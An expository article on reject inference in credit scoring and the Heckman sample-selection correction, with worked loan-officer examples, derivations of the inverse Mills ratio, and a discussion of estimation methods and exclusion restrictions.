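# Reject inference and the Heckman correction: training decision models on previously accepted applicants only

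## Why outcomes are known only for accepted applicants

Credit scoring uses statistical models to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. A lender builds such a model, called a scorecard, from its past loans. The model relates what each borrower's application recorded, such as income, age and existing debts, to whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. But the lender made those loans only to applicants it accepted, so nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. The new scorecard has to judge people like them too.

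Records of this kind are accepted-only data, in which outcomes are recorded for accepted applicants and missing for everyone else. Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, which they call reject inference. Computer scientists call the same gap the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges' bail decisions. Econometricians have had a correction for selected samples since 1979, when James Heckman published a model with one equation for who enters the sample and another for their outcomes.

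### One lender and 1,000 applicants

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers decided on the applications, and the company recorded repayment only for the loans they approved. It wanted to know whether machine learning could improve the decisions. Officers in such a system may act on what D'Amour calls "intangibles", things they notice about an applicant that never enter the records.

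Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and records only whether each has a high or low income. All 600 applicants with high incomes get loans, and 5% of them default. A loan officer interviews the 400 with low incomes before deciding whether to accept them. The officer learns in the interview whether the applicant has a steady employer, but does not record it. The default rate would be 10% for the 200 applicants with a steady employer and 40% for the 200 without one. The officer accepts 180 of the first group and 20 of the second.

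| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Rejected | Defaults there would have been among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 600 | 600 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, steady employer | 200 | 180 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Low income, no steady employer | 200 | 20 | 8 | 180 | 72 |
| Low income, both groups | 400 | 200 | 26 (13%) | 200 | 74 (37%) |

The lender's file now contains 200 low-income loans, with a default rate of 13%. The rejected low-income applicants would have defaulted at 37%, and the band as a whole at 25%. An analyst who takes 13% as the risk of lending to low-income applicants therefore underestimates it by almost half, and the error grows with the officer's skill at screening. If the officer had accepted only the steadily employed, the band's default rate in the file would be 10%.

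Some notation helps from here on. X stands for an applicant's recorded characteristics, here the income band. S is 1 if the lender accepts the applicant and 0 if it does not. Y is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. For a rejected applicant Y still has a meaning, namely what the applicant would have done with the loan, but nobody observes it. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, a study of how much risk hidden outcomes can conceal, uses three probabilities that locate the gap exactly:

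- π(x) = P(S = 1 | X = x), the share of applicants with characteristics x whom the lender accepts
- p₁(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 1), the default rate among those it accepts
- p₀(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = 0), the default rate there would have been among those it rejects

The default rate of all applicants with characteristics x is then

P(Y = 1 | X = x) = π(x) p₁(x) + (1 − π(x)) p₀(x).

For the low-income band this gives 0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.25. The lender can compute every quantity on the right side of the equation except p₀(x), and any method of reject inference amounts to a claim about its value.

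### When the accepted can stand in for the rejected

The simplest assumption is that p₀(x) equals p₁(x), meaning that rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same file. Whether this holds depends on why the outcomes are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases, which *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies to credit.

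Outcomes are missing completely at random if acceptance depends on neither the characteristics nor the outcome, so that P(S | X, Y) = P(S). The lender would have to choose at random from all 1,000 applicants. No ordinary lender does this, and Kozodoi and colleagues set the case aside.

Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) if, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, acceptance is unrelated to the outcome: P(S | X, Y) = P(S | X). Acceptance may still depend on those characteristics, so the pattern of missing data can be far from random despite the name. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* gives the example of a calculus course in which students with low scores on an initial test tend to drop out before the final one. The final scores are still missing at random if, among students with the same initial score, dropping out is a matter of chance.

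Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) if acceptance S is still related to the outcome Y given the recorded features X, that is, if P(S | X, Y) ≠ P(S | X). In the loan officer's example, 400 low-income applicants look the same in the file, but the officer accepts 26 of the 100 who would default (26%) and 174 of the 300 who would repay (58%). The rates differ because having a steady employer, which the file does not record, affects both the officer's decision and repayment.

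The same decisions would count as MAR if the officer had recorded the employer. Among steadily employed applicants, 10% default, whether accepted or rejected, and among the others 40% do. An analyst with that extra column could recover the true rate of 25%, though the 40% would be based on only 20 loans. Whether decisions are MAR therefore depends on the lender's records as well as its decision process, and they can stop being MAR even if no decision changes. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders that have to stop using a characteristic their earlier scorecard relied on, for instance because of new privacy rules, and staff who override the scorecard, for instance by rejecting an applicant with a court judgment for debt that the model does not take into account. A lender that always follows one scorecard and keeps all of its inputs is in the MAR case.

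Suppose now that the lender drops the interview and accepts half of the low-income band at random. On average, the 200 accepted people include 100 with a steady employer and 100 without, and they default at 25%, the rate of the whole band. The outcomes are MAR, so the default rate among accepted applicants is a sound estimate for the band. But an analyst can't tell from the file alone how the lender chose. If the band's true default rate were 13%, random acceptance could produce the same record as the officer's interviews: 200 loans with 26 defaults, and 200 applicants with no outcome. The analyst therefore has to know or assume how the lender decided.

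MAR alone is not enough either. If the lender rejects the whole low-income band, acceptance depends only on income, so the outcomes are MAR, but none are observed in that band. This violates overlap, the condition that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, π(x) > 0 for every x. The lender's data are then as consistent with a 5% default rate in the low-income band as with a 95% rate, and any prediction there extrapolates from people with higher incomes. The officer's rule, which accepted half the band, had overlap but not MAR.

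Large lenders do reject whole score bands. LendingClub, a US online lender, published data on its rejected applications as well as its loans. Mansouri counts 390,644 applications for 2012, of which 53,367 became loans. The lender required a credit score of at least 660 that year, and none of the 180,903 applications (46%) below that score led to a loan. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, finds the same floor in the 2014 data, where the lowest score that received a loan was 662 and 66% of declined applications had lower scores.

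Overlap can also exist but be too thin to help. Bücker reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 63.4% of its existing customers and 6.5% of the new ones. Under MAR, an analyst can in principle make the accepted applicants represent all applicants by weighting each one by 1/π(x). In the lottery above, each accepted low-income borrower would count twice. At the German bank, one borrower would count for 307 applicants. By the usual measure of effective sample size, the 4,000 accepted applicants would then carry about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

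Results in this area therefore often require both MAR and overlap. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies a decision rule's performance exactly under MAR with strict overlap. When the decision-maker sees more than the records contain, the paper obtains only partial identification, meaning a set of possible values that the data cannot narrow further. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard adjustments for sample selection often fail even when the decision-maker saw nothing beyond the records.

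### A wrong model and a flattering test

Accepted-only data cause two separate problems. The first is in training, where the model learns the wrong risk for people unlike those in the sample. A model fitted to the officer's file using only income predicts a 13% risk of default for the low-income band, which is correct for applicants who have passed the interview. If the lender then abolishes the interview and relies on the model, and loans lose money above a 20% risk of default, it will lend to the entire band. It will expect 52 defaults among the band's 400 applicants and get 100.

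The missing outcomes also undermine testing. A careful lender checks the model's predictions against past loans kept out of training, but the officer accepted those borrowers too. The model predicted that 13% of low-income borrowers would default, and 13% of the held-out ones do, so its predictions look accurate even though they haven't been tested on the applicants the officer rejected.

Judging models on accepted loans alone would also lead the lender to discard a better model. Suppose a rival model predicts the true 25% for the band. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On the accepted low-income loans, the wrong model scores 0.113 and the right one 0.128. On the whole band, the wrong model scores 0.202 and the right one 0.188. Adding more accepted loans would not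 correct the ranking.

Testing a model on accepted applicants can be misleading even when training on them is not. In the lottery variant, the model learns the correct 25% default rate for the risky band. But the 800 accepted borrowers default at 10%, while all 1,000 applicants would default at 13%, because half of the risky band is missing from the accepted group. Kozodoi and colleagues note that, in general, a model that estimates the probability of default directly, such as logistic regression, needs no correction under MAR, whereas testing on accepted cases makes a scorecard look better than it is under both MAR and MNAR.

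Their simulation gives a rough idea of how large these effects can be. An artificial lender repeatedly accepted the applicants with the lowest predicted risk, observed their repayment, and retrained its model on the accumulated data. The performance measure was the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants whom the final model rated safest. That rate was about 1.4% when measured on accepted cases, but about 21% on a representative sample of new applicants, so the lender's estimate was too low by about 20 percentage points. The training damage, meaning the gap between this model and one trained on the outcomes of all applicants, was smaller, at about 6 points. All of this happened under MAR, but overlap failed because certain values of one characteristic, including the most common ones in the population, never appeared among the accepted applicants.

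The designers of a simulation choose how risky its applicants are, but there is a similar contrast in data from a real lender. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random to see their outcomes. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% among the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

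D'Amour noticed at the microlender that when the model disagreed with the loan officers, the team could check the model's decision only if it was stricter. In those cases the officers had made the loan, and the repayment record showed whether a refusal would have been justified. When the model would have lent and the officers had refused, there was no loan to look at. A lender can thus learn from its own files that it has been too generous, but not that it has been too strict, which it would need to know before extending credit to more people.

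Scoring the rejected applicants does not supply their missing outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025) trained a credit model for small Malaysian businesses on approved applicants and then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The model rated none of them low-risk, and the paper takes this as support for extending it to new applicants. But repayment outcomes were not available for any of the 264, so the test shows only that the model tends to agree with the earlier decisions. The invented lender's income model would also pass this test. It predicts a 13% default rate for every rejected applicant, well above the 5% it predicts for high incomes, but their true rate is 37%.

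### The same gap outside lending

In bail decisions, release corresponds to acceptance, since a court sees whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* notes that conventional risk predictions for these decisions use only the misconduct of released defendants. Over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use such tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). An employer sees the work only of the people it hired, and a payment company that blocks a suspicious transfer may never find out whether it was fraudulent. A literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) gives further examples, including child welfare assessments, financial audits and social media moderation.

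This problem takes two forms in medicine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes the familiar form, in which a hospital has basic measurements for all its patients but a definitive diagnosis only for those whom a doctor sent for the test. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a more severe form. Of 2,497 cardiac arrest patients, 1,429 had their treatment limited, for instance because doctors withdrew life support, or died of another condition before anyone could tell whether they would have regained consciousness. Several prediction models ranked the remaining patients about equally well but gave substantially different chances of recovery for the 1,429. The usual test would not have revealed these differences, because it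 covers only patients with a known outcome.

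## How the Heckman correction works

### Wages of women who do not work

The correction grew out of a problem in studying how schooling affects what women can earn: economists have wage records only for women with jobs. *Shadow Prices, Market Wages and Labor Supply* (Heckman, 1974) compares two prices for a married woman's time. Her market wage is what an employer would pay her, and it rises with schooling and experience. Her shadow price, or asking wage, is the lowest pay that would make an hour of work worthwhile to her, and it depends on factors such as her husband's wage, the household's assets and the number of children. She takes a job if her market wage exceeds her shadow price at zero hours of work.

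The market wage and the lowest wage a woman would accept also depend on factors missing from the data. A woman whose market wage is high for her schooling is more likely to work, so such women are overrepresented in the records. This effect is stronger among women from wealthy households, who will work only for an unusually good offer, than among women with no other income, who will accept almost any. Among working women, the part of the wage due to unrecorded factors is therefore related to the recorded characteristics, and an ordinary regression gives those characteristics the wrong coefficients.

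Heckman's 1974 method used data on women without jobs as well as those with jobs. The wages that women without jobs could earn are not observed, but the fact that they don't work is evidence about how those wages compare with the value they place on their time. In 1979 Heckman published a simpler method, which treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of the regression, then estimates that variable and adds it. A lender's accepted applicants correspond to the working women, except that the lender makes the choice.

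### The two equations

The model has a selection equation and an outcome equation:

S = 1 if w′γ + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

y = f(x) + ε, which the lender observes only if S = 1

Here w holds the recorded characteristics that affect acceptance, and γ holds their weights. The weighted sum w′γ is the selection index, a score for how acceptable an applicant looks based on those characteristics. The recorded characteristics that affect the outcome are x, and f is the relationship the lender wants to learn, which in Heckman's version is a weighted sum x′β. The term u stands for everything unrecorded that affects acceptance, and ε stands for everything unrecorded that affects the outcome. The steady employer that the loan officer heard about but did not record raises u, and it also enters ε because it affects repayment.

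Heckman assumed that u and ε follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve with a mean of zero and the correlation between them is ρ. The standard deviation of ε is σ. The model sets the standard deviation of u to 1, because the data show only whether an applicant was above the threshold, not by how much. Under these assumptions, the probability of acceptance, π in the previous section, is Φ(w′γ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

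The average outcome among accepted applicants follows in three steps, which Greene (2010), in *Limited Dependent Variables*, sets out as theorems about truncated distributions.

1. Two jointly normal errors can always be split so that ε = ρσu + v, where v has mean zero and is independent of u.
2. Acceptance depends on u but not on v. Among accepted applicants v therefore still averages zero, and the mean of ε is ρσ times the mean of u. Since the lender accepts only when u > −w′γ, that is ρσ E[u | u > −w′γ].
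3. For any number c, the mean of a standard normal variable that exceeds −c is φ(c)/Φ(c), where φ is the normal density. (The integral of tφ(t) from −c upwards is φ(c), and dividing by Φ(c), the probability of exceeding −c, gives the mean.)

Economists call the ratio λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c) the inverse Mills ratio. Putting the steps together gives

E[y | x, w, S = 1] = f(x) + ρσ λ(w′γ).

The last term is the average error that selection introduces. It is small for applicants whom the lender nearly always accepts, since λ approaches zero as the acceptance probability approaches 1. It grows as acceptance becomes rarer, because someone who gets a loan despite a weak application must have had something unrecorded in their favour.

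Suppose y is the lender's profit on a loan in thousands of dollars, ρσ is 0.5, and equal numbers of applicants are strong, middling and weak. On average, loans to strong applicants would earn 1.00, loans to middling ones 0.50, and loans to weak ones 0.

| | Strong | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection index w′γ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability of acceptance | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Inverse Mills ratio λ | 0.29 | 0.80 | 1.53 |
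| Mean profit, all applicants | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Selection bias, 0.5 × λ | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Mean profit, accepted | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Mean profit, rejected | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.14 |

The bottom row comes from applying the same reasoning to applicants below the threshold, whose mean outcome is f(x) − ρσ φ(w′γ)/(1 − Φ(w′γ)). This mean corresponds to p₀(x) for default rates. The lender has no outcomes for rejected applicants, so the model assumes that their unrecorded causes are the lower part of the same bell curve whose upper part the lender has seen.

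### Selection as an omitted variable

A lender that regresses profit on applicant quality, using only its accepted loans, sees mean profits of 1.14 for strong applicants, 0.90 for middling ones and 0.76 for weak ones. Weak applicants appear to earn it only 0.38 less than strong ones, when the true gap is 1.00. The regression omits λ, which is higher for weak applicants, so it attributes profits from the officer's screening to their paper characteristics. This is omitted-variable bias, and Greene gives its size for a characteristic that appears in both equations. If the coefficient is β in the outcome equation and γ in the selection equation, the apparent effect among the accepted is β − γρσδ, where δ = λ(λ + w′γ) always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, β and ρσ are 0.5 and γ is 1. For middling applicants δ is 0.64, so the apparent effect is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.18.

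The same error can make an irrelevant variable look important. Suppose that having children keeps some women out of work but has no effect on the wage an employer would offer them. Among working women, mothers have a higher λ than other women with the same schooling, so a regression that omits λ will show a difference in pay between them even though employers treat them alike.

If ρ is zero, the extra term vanishes for every applicant. The officer may still act on unrecorded information, but that information is unrelated to the outcome. Within Heckman's model, MAR is the special case ρ = 0, and an estimate of ρ measures how far the lender's decisions depart from MAR.

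### Why reweighting does not remove the bias

Reweighting by 1/π, the usual remedy under MAR, would count each accepted strong applicant in the example 1.2 times, each middling one twice and each weak one 6.3 times. But every accepted weak applicant gets the same weight, so their mean profit stays at 0.76, while the mean for all weak applicants is zero. The weights correct the proportions of strong, middling and weak applicants in the data, but not the bias that arises because the accepted applicants in each group are the better ones.

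If there are 1,000 applicants of each kind, the true mean profit across all 3,000 is 0.50. The plain average over accepted loans is 1.02, and reweighting lowers it only to 0.94. Reweighting also raises the average selection bias per loan from 0.29 to 0.44, because it gives the largest weights to the applicants with the largest λ.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the same in a simulation. The simulation had 2,000 cases, with the outcomes of about half hidden and a correlation of up to 0.9 between the selection and outcome errors. Neural networks trained on the visible cases produced 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, in regions where cases had at most a 30% chance of selection, the unweighted networks' intervals contained it 64.4% of the time. Weighting with the exact selection probabilities,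 which no real lender would know, lowered this to 43.1%. Networks with a Heckman correction reached 88.9%, and their predictions had almost no bias. When the errors were uncorrelated, the uncorrected networks did not have this problem.

The simulation's conditions favoured Heckman's method. Its errors were bivariate normal, as the correction assumes, and it included a variable that affected selection but not the outcome. Without that variable, the correction also did badly. The simulation's result for reweighting doesn't depend on these advantages, because reweighting used the exact selection probabilities, which is its best case.

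### Estimating the model

Heckman's two-step method works as follows.

1. Fit a probit model, a regression for yes/no outcomes based on the normal distribution, to the decisions on all applicants, accepted and rejected. This estimates γ. Then compute each accepted applicant's λ from their estimated selection index.
2. Regress the outcome on x and λ by least squares, using the accepted applicants only. The coefficients on x estimate β, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

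In the example, the mean profit of accepted loans falls by 0.245 from strong to middling applicants, while λ rises by 0.510. From middling to weak applicants, profit falls by 0.136 and λ rises by 0.727. Only coefficients of 0.5 on applicant quality and 0.5 on λ fit both changes, and these are the true values. The lender scores a new applicant with f(x) alone, without the λ term, because it wants the expected profit for all applicants with those characteristics, not only those an officer would have approved.

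This recovery worked because λ does not change by equal amounts between the three groups and because the example's errors are exactly normal. Real estimates need a more reliable basis, normally a variable that affects acceptance but not the outcome.

The standard errors that a regression program prints for the second step are wrong for two reasons. First, the usual formula assumes that the errors have constant variance, but selection narrows the spread of outcomes more for applicants with a low chance of acceptance. The variance of the remaining error is σ²(1 − ρ²δ). With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, it is 0.91 for strong applicants and 0.80 for weak ones. Second, the regression treats λ as known, although the lender estimated it, and any mistake in estimating γ affects the λ of every accepted applicant. Heckman derived a formula that corrects for both problems.

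The alternative is to estimate both equations together by maximum likelihood, which looks for the parameter values that make the whole record most probable. A rejected applicant contributes the probability of rejection, Φ(−w′γ). An accepted one, with standardised error e = (y − f(x))/σ, contributes

(1/σ) φ(e) × Φ( (w′γ + ρe) / √(1 − ρ²) ).

The first factor in an accepted applicant's likelihood is the probability density of the outcome given characteristics x. The second is the probability that the lender would accept the applicant given that outcome. If ρ is positive, this probability is higher for loans that are more profitable than x predicts. If ρ is zero, the second factor reduces to Φ(w′γ), and the likelihood separates into an ordinary probit and regression with no parameters in common.

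Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently than the two-step method and keeps ρ between −1 and 1. The two-step method computes ρ indirectly, from the coefficient on λ and the spread of the residuals, and can give a value outside that range. Even so, Greene reports that researchers use the two-step method far more often. It also avoids a problem with flexible models. When Howe fitted a neural network for f by maximum likelihood, the network tended to absorb the selection bias into f early in training, and the estimate of ρ shrank towards zero, in one case to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding ρ at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 training rounds solved the problem.

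The two-step method and maximum likelihood can give different estimates from the same data. Greene applies both to data on 753 married women, 428 of whom had paid work. The estimated value of a year of education is $0.48 an hour with least squares on the working women, $0.42 with the two-step method and $0.46 with maximum likelihood. The estimate of ρ is −0.34 with the two-step method and −0.13 with maximum likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are compatible with no selection effect, and the correction may have changed the estimates without improving them.

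Sources differ on how much the two-step method depends on normal errors. Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, describes it as robust to departures from joint normality, while Greene argues that it needs the assumption as much as maximum likelihood does, since the formula for λ comes from it. The derivation above supports a position between the two. It assumes that u is normal and that the mean of ε is linear in u, but it allows v to have any distribution. The two-step method therefore requires a normal selection error but not a normal outcome error.

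The normality assumption matters in practice. Ding reanalysed three published data sets using a t distribution, which allows more extreme values than the normal distribution. All three showed signs of such values, and whether there appeared to be a selection effect depended heavily on which distribution the model used. A test of ρ = 0 in Heckman's model therefore cannot establish from the lender's file alone whether outcomes are MAR, because the result also depends on what the model assumes about people whose outcomes the lender never observed.

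### When the outcome is yes or no

Most lenders want to predict default, which is a yes-or-no outcome. The probit with selection adapts the Heckman model to such outcomes and goes back to Van de Ven and van Praag's *The demand for deductibles in private health insurance* (1981). It assumes that a borrower defaults (Y = 1) if x′β + ε is above zero. The model now sets the standard deviation of both errors to 1, because their scale cannot be estimated from yes-or-no data. Greene reports that Boyes, Hoffman and Lowe used this framework for loan default in 1989 and that he applied it to credit cards in 1992.

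Write Φ₂(a, b, ρ) for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively. The likelihood then has three kinds of entry:

- rejected: 1 − Φ(w′γ)
- accepted and defaulted: Φ₂(x′β, w′γ, ρ)
- accepted and repaid: Φ₂(−x′β, w′γ, −ρ)

The default rate among accepted applicants is the second entry divided by the probability of acceptance, Φ₂(x′β, w′γ, ρ)/Φ(w′γ). Because Y = 1 now means a bad outcome, an officer who screens well produces a negative ρ. Suppose ρ is −0.46 and every applicant has a 25% chance of default. Accepted applicants with selection indices of 1, 0 and −1 then default at rates of 20%, 13% and 6%, so the group least likely to be accepted has the lowest default rate in the lender's files.

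Analysts often take the shortcut of computing λ from the first-step probit and adding it as a variable to an ordinary probit or logistic regression for default. Greene points out that this gives the wrong conditional probability, and lists studies that did it, including Van de Ven and van Praag's and one of Greene's own. In a linear regression only the average of ε matters, and λ captures exactly how selection shifts that average. But the chance of default depends on the whole distribution of ε, which selection also narrows and skews. In the example, adding λ to a probit with a coefficient of −0.46 gives default rates of 21%, 15% and 8% instead of the correct 20%, 13% and 6%. Fitting the model would partly compensate by making the coefficient more negative, around −0.57. The default rates would then be close in all three groups, but the coefficient would no longer be the correlation. Logistic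 regression adds another mismatch because it assumes logistic errors, while λ comes from the normal distribution.

The estimated ρ can differ in sign from the simple correlation between selection and outcome. Greene fits the model to German health data, in which about 87% of people have public insurance, to study whether they visit a doctor during the year. The estimated ρ is −0.93, which means that unrecorded causes of having this insurance go with unrecorded causes of staying away from doctors, after the model has allowed for recorded characteristics such as age and income. The simple correlation between having the insurance and visiting a doctor, on a comparable scale, is slightly positive, at 0.12.

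Estimates of ρ are often very imprecise. The manual for *heckprobit*, the command that fits this model in the statistics package Stata, gives an example with data on 95 families and a made-up selection rule. The estimate of ρ is −0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.999 to 0.962, which covers nearly every possible value. A likelihood-ratio test comparing the joint model with two separate probits gives no evidence against ρ = 0.

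Ho (1982), in *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model*, measured how much precision is lost when some outcomes are missing. Ho's example is a committee of two that passes a motion only if both members vote yes. In the case that matches lending, an observer always sees the first member's vote but sees the second's only if the first voted yes. Ho compared the variance of the estimates in such cases with their variance when both votes are always visible. The loss of precision was larger when more votes were hidden, which for a lender means a higher rejection rate. Knowing ρ in advance made the other estimates much more precise. Meng and Schmidt (1985) examined the same question in *On the Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model*, published in the *International Economic Review*.

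The loan officer example in the previous section shows why ρ is both important and hard to estimate. In the low-income band, half the applicants were accepted and 13% of those defaulted. The model fits this record exactly with ρ at −0.46 and a default rate of 25% for the whole band, which is the true rate. It fits equally well with ρ at zero and a default rate of 13%, or with ρ at −0.8 and a default rate of 42%. The model has three unknowns for this band (the selection index, the default index and ρ), but the file contains only two numbers, the acceptance rate and the default rate among the accepted. To estimate ρ, the lender needs applicants who differ in their chance of acceptance but not in their risk.

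## What the exclusion restriction does, and what happens without one

### Two officers and a lottery

An instrument is a variable that affects an applicant's chance of acceptance but has no direct effect on the outcome. In Heckman's model, it appears in the selection equation but not in the outcome equation. The assumption that it can be left out of the outcome equation is called an exclusion restriction.

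Suppose the lender now receives 800 low-income applicants, half of them with a steady employer as before, and randomly assigns 400 to each of two loan officers. The strict officer makes the same decisions as the officer in the earlier example, and the lenient one accepts more people.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Accepted | 200 | 300 | 100 |
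| Defaults | 26 | 63 | 37 |
| Default rate | 13% | 21% | 37% |

The lottery makes the two groups of 400 differ only by chance, so the lenient officer's file contains loans like the strict officer's plus 100 others. Those 100 account for the 37 additional defaults. The lender now knows the default rate, 37%, for some of the applicants the strict officer would reject. It still has no outcomes for the 100 applicants the lenient officer rejects. If they also defaulted at 37%, there would be 63 + 37 = 100 defaults among 400 applicants, or 25%, which is the true rate.

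That last step is an extrapolation, and a different assumption gives a different answer. Data from one officer could not determine ρ in the probit with selection, but two officers give four numbers (two acceptance rates and two default rates) for four unknowns. The model fits them exactly with ρ at about −0.63 and a default rate of 32% for the band, which implies that 65 of the last 100 applicants would default. It assumes that the officers' unrecorded information follows a bell curve, so risk keeps rising as acceptance moves further down the curve. In the example, the unrecorded information is only whether the applicant has a steady employer, and the proportion who have one is the same in the last 100 applicants as in the 100 before them.

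The instrument thus measures the risk of applicants on whom the officers disagree, but the lender has to guess the risk of those whom both reject. Even without a guess, the lenient officer's file limits the band's default rate to between 16%, if none of the last 100 would default, and 41%, if all of them would. With the strict officer's file alone, the range is 6.5% to 56.5%.

The calculation for a continuous outcome such as profit is similar. Suppose the strict officer accepts 50% of the middling applicants from the previous section and the lenient one accepts 75%. The inverse Mills ratio λ is then 0.80 for the strict officer's loans and 0.42 for the lenient officer's, and the loans' mean profits are 0.90 and 0.71. These applicants have the same recorded characteristics, so f(x) is the same for both officers and the difference in profit can come only from λ. Dividing the difference in profit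 by the difference in λ gives 0.5, the true value of ρσ. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.80 from 0.90 gives 0.50, the true mean profit for all middling applicants.

### What the lender can test and what it must argue

An instrument must affect acceptance among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, but must not directly affect the outcome.

The lender can test whether the instrument shifts acceptance, because it knows its decision on every applicant. Here the two officers' acceptance rates are 50% and 75%. The size of the shift matters too. If the lenient officer had accepted only 210 people, the estimate would rest on 10 extra loans, and a few chance defaults in either group would badly distort it.

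It is harder to establish whether the instrument affects the outcome other than through selection. The lottery prevents a manager from sending the difficult cases to the more experienced officer, which would give the two officers different applicants, but an officer could still affect repayment after the loan is made. Suppose the lenient officer phones borrowers who fall behind, and the calls prevent 12 of the 63 defaults. The file then shows 51 defaults, the 100 extra loans appear to bring only 25, and the estimate for the band falls to 76 in 400, or 19%. The calls lowered the default rate on the officer's own loans by 4 percentage points, but the estimate for the band is 6 points too low.

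The calculation also assumes that the lenient officer would accept everyone the strict one accepts. Heckman's selection equation implies this, because changing the officer only adds a fixed amount to each applicant's index. Real officers may disagree about which applicants are good.

Data can sometimes refute these assumptions. If the lenient officer's 300 loans had produced only 20 defaults, fewer than the strict officer's 26, the 100 extra loans would have to account for minus six, which is impossible. But estimates of 37% and 25% both pass this check, even though the second is wrong. Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007), in *Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of Heckman's method in criminology, conclude that researchers have to justify an exclusion on substantive grounds. They suggest the strength of the evidence as a possible instrument in studies of prison sentences, because early work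 indicated that it affects whether a court convicts but not how long the sentence is. They also describe a study of teenage employment and delinquency that used depression and dating as instruments for having a job, but didn't explain why these would have no effect on delinquency.

Good instruments are rare. An instrument must affect acceptance without directly affecting the outcome, and Toomet and Henningsen (2008), in *Sample Selection Models in R*, remark that these two conditions tend to contradict each other. In lending, officers and scorecards use a characteristic because it seems to predict repayment, so most of what affects acceptance also belongs in the outcome equation. Instruments are even harder to find when the acceptance rule is learned from data.

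Instruments are more plausible when they come from how an organisation collects its data. In household surveys, Dolgikh and Potanin (2026), in *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model*, give the example of the interviewer's age, education and gender, which may influence whether people reveal what they spend on food but are unlikely to influence the spending itself. Researchers can also create an instrument. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) cites work by DiNardo and colleagues, who randomly varied how hard they tried to reach participants in Moving to Opportunity, a US housing experiment. A lender could similarly assign applicants to loan officers at random, and some studies of judges and loan officers rely on assignment that is close to random.

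### Relying on the curve of the inverse Mills ratio

Software will fit Heckman's model without an instrument, although the Stata manual recommends one. If the same characteristics appear in both equations, λ is a function of those characteristics alone. The regression can then separate x′β from ρσλ only because x′β is linear in the characteristics and λ is nonlinear. Econometricians call this identification by functional form.

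But λ is nearly straight over much of its range. It is 1.14 for applicants with a 31% chance of acceptance, 0.80 at 50% and 0.51 at 69%. A straight line from the first value to the last would pass through 0.83 in the middle, only 0.03 above the curve. With ρσ at 0.5 and profit in thousands of dollars, this gap amounts to about $14 per loan. If individual loans vary around their expected profit by $1,000, which is the σ = 1 of the earlier example, the average profit over 5,000 loans to applicants with about a 50% chance of acceptance has a standard error that is also about $14.

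Toomet and Henningsen illustrate the consequences with simulations. They drew 500 cases from a model with normal errors, a true ρ of −0.7 and a true slope of 1 in the outcome equation, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood.

| Simulation | Estimate of ρ (standard error) | Estimate of the slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| With an instrument | −0.54 (0.15) | 0.73 (0.16) |
| No instrument, x between 0 and 1 | −0.13 (0.73) | 1.40 (0.45) |
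| No instrument, x between −5 and 5 | −0.77 (0.09) | 0.95 (0.05) |

Without an instrument, and with acceptance probabilities between 50% and 84%, the data contained almost no information about ρ. Widening the range of x solved the problem, still without an instrument. Almost no cases with x below −2 were selected, but almost all cases with x above 2 were, so λ was close to zero for those high-x cases and the regression could estimate the true line directly from them. Econometricians call this identification at infinity, because it relies on cases whose selection index is so high that selection is nearly certain.

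In the original example, the 600 high-income applicants play this role. The lender accepts all of them, so their loans show how high-income people repay, without selection bias. The lender can use these loans to correct the estimate for low-income people only if the outcome equation has the same shape in both groups, and the lender can't check this where the officer screens applicants.

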